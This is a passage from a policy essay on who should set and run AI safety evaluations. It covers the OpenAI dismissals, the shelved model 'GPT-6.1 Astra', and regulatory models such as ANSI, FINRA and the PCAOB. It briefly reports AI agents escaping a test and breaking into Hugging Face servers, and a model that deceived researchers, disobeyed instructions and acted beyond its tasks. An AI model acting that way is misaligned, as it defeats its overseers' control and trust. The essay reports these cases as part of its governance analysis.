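The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Chan (2026) sets out both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, the evaluation group. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details.

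Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

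Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak's job may have been to talk to METR, and he may still have broken a rule about what he could share. Outsiders can't judge because OpenAI hasn't said what the information was. METR had already published its detailed report in late August, so there is no sign the dismissals changed its findings.

Later evaluations may suffer more. The researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who has seen colleagues lose their jobs, and doesn't know exactly which rule they broke, has good reason to tell an evaluator less. This could happen even if OpenAI's reasons were proper, and an evaluator would find it hard to detect what employees had left out.

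### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

A few days before the news of the dismissals, OpenAI gave the best recent example of a developer acting on its own unfavourable tests. On 28 September it confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises press reports that the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and done things beyond its assigned tasks.

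This is evidence against the view that developers will always find a way to pass their own tests. People expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, which is a valuable ability. OpenAI had also counted refusals against itself when scoring an earlier model's knowledge of biology.

But the delay was fairly easy for OpenAI, since it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before. The faults would also have bothered its own customers, who don't want an assistant that lies and opens apps without permission. OpenAI would have had less commercial reason to hold back a model that endangered only other people. It also ran the tests and set the standard itself, so the decision shows that the standard could stop a release, but not whether it was strict enough.

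### How the cases came to light

| Case | Who revealed it | What made this possible |
|---|---|---|
| Private versions on Arena | Researchers from Cohere and several universities | Data from contests, some public and some that they collected |
| OpenAI's rights over FrontierMath | A contractor, then Epoch | Inside knowledge |
| o3's lower score | Epoch | A released model and a private set of problems |
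| Faults in SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | Public questions and money for an audit |
| The dismissals | *The Wall Street Journal*, then the researchers | Insiders willing to talk |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | *The Wall Street Journal*, then OpenAI | Press reports that OpenAI confirmed |

In each case, somebody had data or inside knowledge and chose to use it. Cases without such a person would be missing from the list, so it can't show how often developers influence tests.

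The cases also concern single tests or single companies. No developer in them changed a rule that its rivals had to follow, so they are weak evidence that developers would capture a standards body. However, a standards body would have to settle many of the same questions for everyone, such as whether private attempts count, who may hold the answers and what employees may tell an evaluator. People who distrusted Arena's ranking could look at another one, but a developer's customers would have no alternative if every company used the same weak standard.

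Outsiders have the least data about the internal tests that developers use to decide whether a model is safe to release. If OpenAI had set its passing threshold a little lower, GPT-6.1 Astra would have passed, and the public would probably never have known that the decision was close.

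## Which rules would let developers contribute without deciding?

Developers should help write test methods and build the tools for running them. Other people should set the thresholds, run the tests used to decide whether a model is ready for release, approve the testers and enforce the rules. Developers know more than anyone about how to test a model, but that doesn't qualify them to say how much risk the public should accept or who may check their work.

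| Task | Developers' role | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting test methods | Advise, and lead on shared tools | Editors who don't work for a developer |
| Setting thresholds | Stay out, apart from public comments | Congress or a public agency |
| Running the tests that decide a release | Advise, and provide access | Independent testers |
| Qualifying testers | Stay out | A public overseer |
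| Enforcing the rules | Stay out | A public agency, with a right of appeal |

### The five tasks

Developers have the most to offer when someone is drafting a test. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found faults that few outsiders could have paid to look for, and Google's engineers knew which changes had raised their Octane scores without helping anyone. But a company that writes the text can leave things out, as the W3C's board did with most of HTML 3.0's features for blind readers. The EU code is a better model, because its chairs listened to developers at length and then decided on the final text themselves.

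In their July article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy would bar all industry money from writing specifications. Developers would instead pay for shared testing tools, which an engineering group such as MLCommons could maintain. Developers could reasonably lead the work on these tools, since rivals can easily inspect a tool that runs a test and logs every attempt.

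Whoever sets the threshold should also set the number of attempts and the computing budget, even though these look like part of the method. In the hypothetical hacking test, raising the number of attempts from 10 to 14 put the same model over the threshold.

A threshold determines how much danger people outside the company must accept, and a developer tends to count only the damage it might have to pay for. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark describe a "democratic deficit" when governments rely on industry for technical standards, because private companies then make choices about values. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so this criticism comes partly from inside the industry. The paper also describes a technical deficit, because legislatures struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones.

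Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* suggests a division of labour that addresses both deficits. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, would work out how to measure risk, Congress or federal rulemaking would set the thresholds, and accredited private testers would apply them. But Congress moves far more slowly than AI does, so it might do better to set an acceptable level of risk and let an agency update the matching test score.

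Developers have to test their own models while building them, and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that these tests can stop a release. But the released version of o3 scored far below OpenAI's figure when Epoch tested it on FrontierMath. An independent tester should therefore produce the result that decides whether a model is released, using the version the company plans to release.

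Evaluators need access, which companies now grant one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose putting access and funding into the same multi-year agreement, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either. An evaluator with a five-year agreement would also have less to fear from writing a harsh report in the second year.

The case for keeping developers out is strongest for decisions about who qualifies as a tester. A company that chooses its own tester can already look for a lenient one, and finding one would be easier if the company also helped decide who qualifies.

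Enforcement by members is also harder in a small industry. FINRA, which polices US brokers, oversees more than 3,200 firms, so expelling one makes little difference to its income. If the six companies that signed the White House Accord paid equally for a similar body, expelling one would cost the body a sixth of its budget. A panel of members judging a case would also consist of the accused company's competitors.

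### ANSI's rules on balance and appeals

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write many US standards, and approves a standard if they followed its rules. Under those rules, an organisation sorts its committee members by interest, such as manufacturers and users. By ANSI's traditional measure, no interest should hold more than a third of the seats on a safety committee, or a majority on any other. The committee has to consider every objection and try to resolve it. Anyone who remains dissatisfied can appeal to the organisation and then to ANSI.

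The limit on seats isn't strict, because ANSI (2007) ruled that a committee must seek balance through outreach but doesn't have to achieve it. A committee with 55% of its members from industry could therefore win approval by showing that it had tried to recruit other people. This outreach wouldn't help charities much if they can't afford to send anyone.

A dispute over electrical wiring shows how a company can get around rules like these. In 1980 a maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires, asked the National Fire Protection Association to allow plastic conduit in the national electrical code, an ANSI-approved standard that already allowed steel conduit. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*, the country's largest producer of steel conduit packed the association's annual meeting with new members who were there only to vote no. The steel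 side recruited 230 people and won by 394 votes to 390.

The plastics company appealed within the association and lost, because the steel side had got around the rules without breaking them. A limit on each interest's votes would have worked better, because most of the 230 recruits' votes would not have counted.

ANSI's own appeals also concentrate on procedure. EC&M's *NEC Survives ANSI Appeal* describes another dispute over the electrical code, in which an appellant named Bravin complained that the board had never addressed his central question of what counts as consensus. Someone who thinks an AI test allows too few attempts could be right and still lose the appeal, as long as the committee had read the objection and answered it.

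The US government could put an AI evaluation standard through this system. Under procedures that NIST (2025) adopted for its computing laboratory, staff write to organisations that may have an interest in a standard and sort them into categories before asking for their votes. Nobody may represent more than one organisation, which stops a consultant from voting for several clients but might not stop a company from acting through several trade associations.

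### FINRA and the SEC

FINRA has powers that ANSI lacks. A brokerage firm that deals with the public generally has to join, pay fees and follow FINRA's rules, and FINRA can inspect, fine or expel it. Two safeguards limit the industry's control. Public governors outnumber industry representatives on the board, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, has to approve most changes to the rules. It publishes proposed changes for comment before deciding, and can also amend the rules itself.

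According to the Cato Institute, Congress strengthened the SEC's control in 1975 after self-regulation had fallen short. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy raise another concern about the board, which they call "composition drift". Public governors can acquire conflicts of interest, so a board can keep a nominal public majority while its priorities move towards the industry's.

FINRA has also expelled firms before the SEC, its supervisor, had reviewed the decision. A federal appeals court found fault with this practice in 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). An expelled firm may have lost its customers by the time it wins a review. A broader challenge to FINRA failed in April 2026.

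The same problem would be worse for an AI developer if a private body could block its model for months. But the Cato Institute argues that government supervision, which the Constitution requires when private bodies exercise coercive power, brings back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. This is a fair objection to copying FINRA in full, but it matters less if a private body only writes methods and a public agency makes the binding decisions.

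A FINRA for AI would probably need Congress to pass a law. According to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. An article in Lawfare suggests building on the Frontier Model Forum, which lacks most of what makes FINRA more than a trade association: legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

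*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model* proposes giving each member company a seat on the board, alongside independent directors whom a federal agency would approve. With six companies, the board would need at least seven independents for a majority. Developers would also lend safety staff to the committees that write audit rules. These staff would know what to look for, but they would be deciding how to inspect the employers they expected to return to. They could more safely help with test methods.

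### Accounting and auditing after Enron

In the United States, one body writes accounting standards and another oversees auditors. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, writes the rules for company accounts. Outside auditors check whether a company has followed them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors' work and can punish auditors. ProMarket describes it as the world's de facto "auditor of auditors". Congress created it in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

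Companies still choose and pay their own auditors under this system. But an auditor that wants to please a client has to consider that the PCAOB may later inspect the same audit. The White House Accord has no equivalent to these inspections.

Separation hasn't kept either board free of pressure. In 1994 FASB dropped a plan to make companies count stock options as an expense, after heavy corporate lobbying and a hostile vote in the Senate. In 2018 US prosecutors charged former employees of the PCAOB and the audit firm KPMG over leaked lists of audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. The lists had let KPMG review those files in advance. Someone who moved from an AI testing body to a developer could leak test questions in the same way.

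Politicians can also weaken an overseer through its appointments. Jacobin's *Donald Trump Is Kneecapping Corporate Oversight* (2026) reports that one new member of the PCAOB was a senior partner at a large audit firm he would now monitor, and that two others came straight from the Trump administration. ProMarket earlier reported a House of Representatives proposal to abolish the board and move its work to the SEC. An AI overseer would need protection from the government in power as well as from developers.

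### Proposals from 2026

Most of the year's American proposals took FINRA as their starting point. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) says that he suggested the model in April and that Google adopted it in June. Hassabis followed in July with a plan for companies to submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the United States.

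Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think such a body could work, but only if its designers separate specifications, testing tools and evaluation from the start. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. They want public-interest organisations to run the evaluations, for example by pairing RAND's experience with classified research with the Center for Democracy & Technology's knowledge of civil rights. They would also certify a company's testing process and continuous monitoring instead of a single score, because models change too fast for one score to mean much.

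Nguyen gave the industry a larger role in October, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026). By then the accord had encouraged its signatories to set standards together, and he expected them to form a self-regulatory organisation that would write safety specifications. Public laboratories, civil society groups and companies that use AI in finance and health care would advise it. If the organisation rejected their advice, they could object publicly or appeal to a government overseer.

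That leaves the decisions to developers, with outsiders contributing, though Nguyen also writes that nobody will trust the six companies to define safety by themselves. The right to escalate would help only if the overseer could change the text.

Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, sets a firmer limit, accepting self-regulatory organisations as only one part of AI regulation. He fears a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. His position fits the division into five tasks fairly well, because private experts can draft a test method without acquiring the power to enforce it. His colleague Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, rejects industry self-regulation and wants workers and civil society to take part in public oversight.

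Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, worries more about the White House. He reads *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided in June, as leaving every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the president. He therefore proposes an independent written standard and outside auditors to check whether developers follow it (Gadinis 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*).

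His model is the board that writes international accounting standards. It began in 1973 as a group of accounting organisations, and the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the board became independent of its funders. Members had to leave their firms and work for the board full-time, and a foundation outside their control paid them. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

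This is good evidence that an industry club can become more independent, but weaker evidence that one can do so without government, because the club needed the SEC's recognition. If the SEC now answers to the president, AI developers would face either White House pressure or no comparable pressure. Developers could seek recognition from other governments, which would give the president less control, but they might then choose the least demanding government.

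Two audit executives focus on who checks the work. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business ties and independent quality reviews. She also wants reports to state what the assessor didn't examine, because customers may take a favourable report on a narrow question as approval of the whole model. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, writing in Federal News Network, also wants rules for auditors. Both executives work for firms that sell audits, so they should advise on auditors' qualifications but not set them, for the same reason that developers shouldn't set their own thresholds.

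### Antitrust law

When rival developers agree on a test, their agreement may also affect competition between them. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised to hold back any model above an alarm line, customers would have fewer products to choose from for a time. A court might accept the safety reason, but the companies would have to consider the risk of a lawsuit.

The conduit case shows that a safety standard doesn't protect companies from antitrust law. According to Judge Lumbard's opinion for the appeals court, the jury awarded the plastics company $3.8 million. The law requires such awards to be tripled, which brings the total to $11.4 million. The Supreme Court upheld the result in 1988. In 1982, it had held an engineering society liable after committee volunteers, including an executive of a dominant manufacturer, helped produce a letter that cast doubt on a smaller rival's boiler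 safety device.

These cases protect a competitor that a standard shuts out. They help much less against a lenient AI test, because a test that every developer passes harms none of them. The people it endangers may not know they have a complaint until after an accident, and antitrust law may not cover it even then. So the threat of lawsuits could discourage a group of developers from setting strict rules and do little to stop weak ones.

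Government supervision can reduce this antitrust risk, since courts have sometimes held that close regulation by the SEC takes the place of antitrust law. The developers' planned Authority has no such supervisor, but it could still lower the risk by publishing its reasons and letting people without a competing product make the final decision.

### Small and open-weight developers

An expensive test can shut out small companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full outside assessment costs $5 million, which is 0.05% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion but 25% for one that earns $20 million. Desai warns that high costs would keep smaller firms out of the system and leave gaps in its coverage.

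The Washington Examiner article proposes exempting start-ups and people who research open systems. This would protect competition, but a small company can build a dangerous model, perhaps by adapting someone else's. Basing the exemption on a model's capabilities would be safer. Every developer could run a cheap screening test, and only models that scored above a certain level would need the full assessment. A common fund could pay for small developers' full assessments.

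Open-weight developers have a different complaint, because some rules would be impossible for them to meet at any price. If a standard required developers to be able to switch off a model after release, nobody could publish a model's weights and comply. A rule about results would be fairer, such as one requiring the model to stay below the alarm line even after a tester had removed its safeguards. An open-weight developer could meet that rule if its model was weak enough. Some open-weight models would still fail, but the reason would be the danger they posed.

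### Testing the safeguards on HTML

Public drafts alone would probably have changed little in 1996. Crocker asked for CLASS, the label for style sheets, in May of that year, eight months before the W3C finished HTML 3.2, and still didn't get it. The W3C had no duty to answer the public. Such a duty might have helped Crocker, whose request would have required almost no work from browser makers, since browsers could ignore a label they didn't support.

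HTML 3.2 could also have required page authors to describe their images without asking browser makers to write any code. HTML 4.0 did require these descriptions 11 months later. A public draft and a duty to reply might have led to both improvements sooner, but they wouldn't have produced browsers that could display equations, because the companies didn't want to build them.

The W3C already had most of these protections when it approved Encrypted Media Extensions, its video copy-protection interface, in 2017. It published drafts, and Berners-Lee answered seven objections in writing. His answers improved parts of the specification and helped others judge his decision, but security researchers still didn't get the promise they wanted. Recording objections is more useful when someone who can change the result has to read them.

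A cap on company votes might have changed that result. Members upheld the decision by 108 votes to 57. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of the supporters and 20 of the opponents were companies, and that a cap limited companies to a third of the total weight. The other 55 members would make up two-thirds, so the 110 company votes would count as 27.5, or a quarter of a vote each. Support would total 40.5 (18 + 22.5) and opposition 42 (37 + 5), so the copy-protection standard would have lost. If 30 of the opponents had been companies instead of 20, it would have narrowly won. Individual votes were confidential, so outsiders can't tell which guess is closer.

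At least three of the seven companies behind HTML 3.2 made browsers, so a one-third cap in 1996 would have required adding at least two members that didn't. But a cap would have mattered less then, because the board worked mainly by persuasion and no vote could have made Netscape or Microsoft build a feature. In 2004, the browser makers left and started the WHATWG after other W3C members outvoted them. A cap on AI developers' votes would carry the same risk unless the law required developers to follow the result.

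Publishing a list of rejected proposals would have taken little work in 1996. The W3C said it had dropped HTML 3.0 because of its size, which explained the need for cuts but not the choice of features to cut. A list would have shown in one place what blind readers lost and given the board a reason to defend those losses. In 2017 a list would have added little, since everyone involved already knew that the W3C had rejected the researchers' covenant.

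The public knew that browser makers had rejected the JPEG XL image format, but not which company had objected or why. This suggests that an AI standards body should publish a list of rejected tests that names the developers who objected and gives their reasons, along with a general description of each test. Only reviewers with security clearance should see the dangerous details. Readers could then learn that the body had dropped a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons because two developers objected to its cost, without seeing any of the questions.
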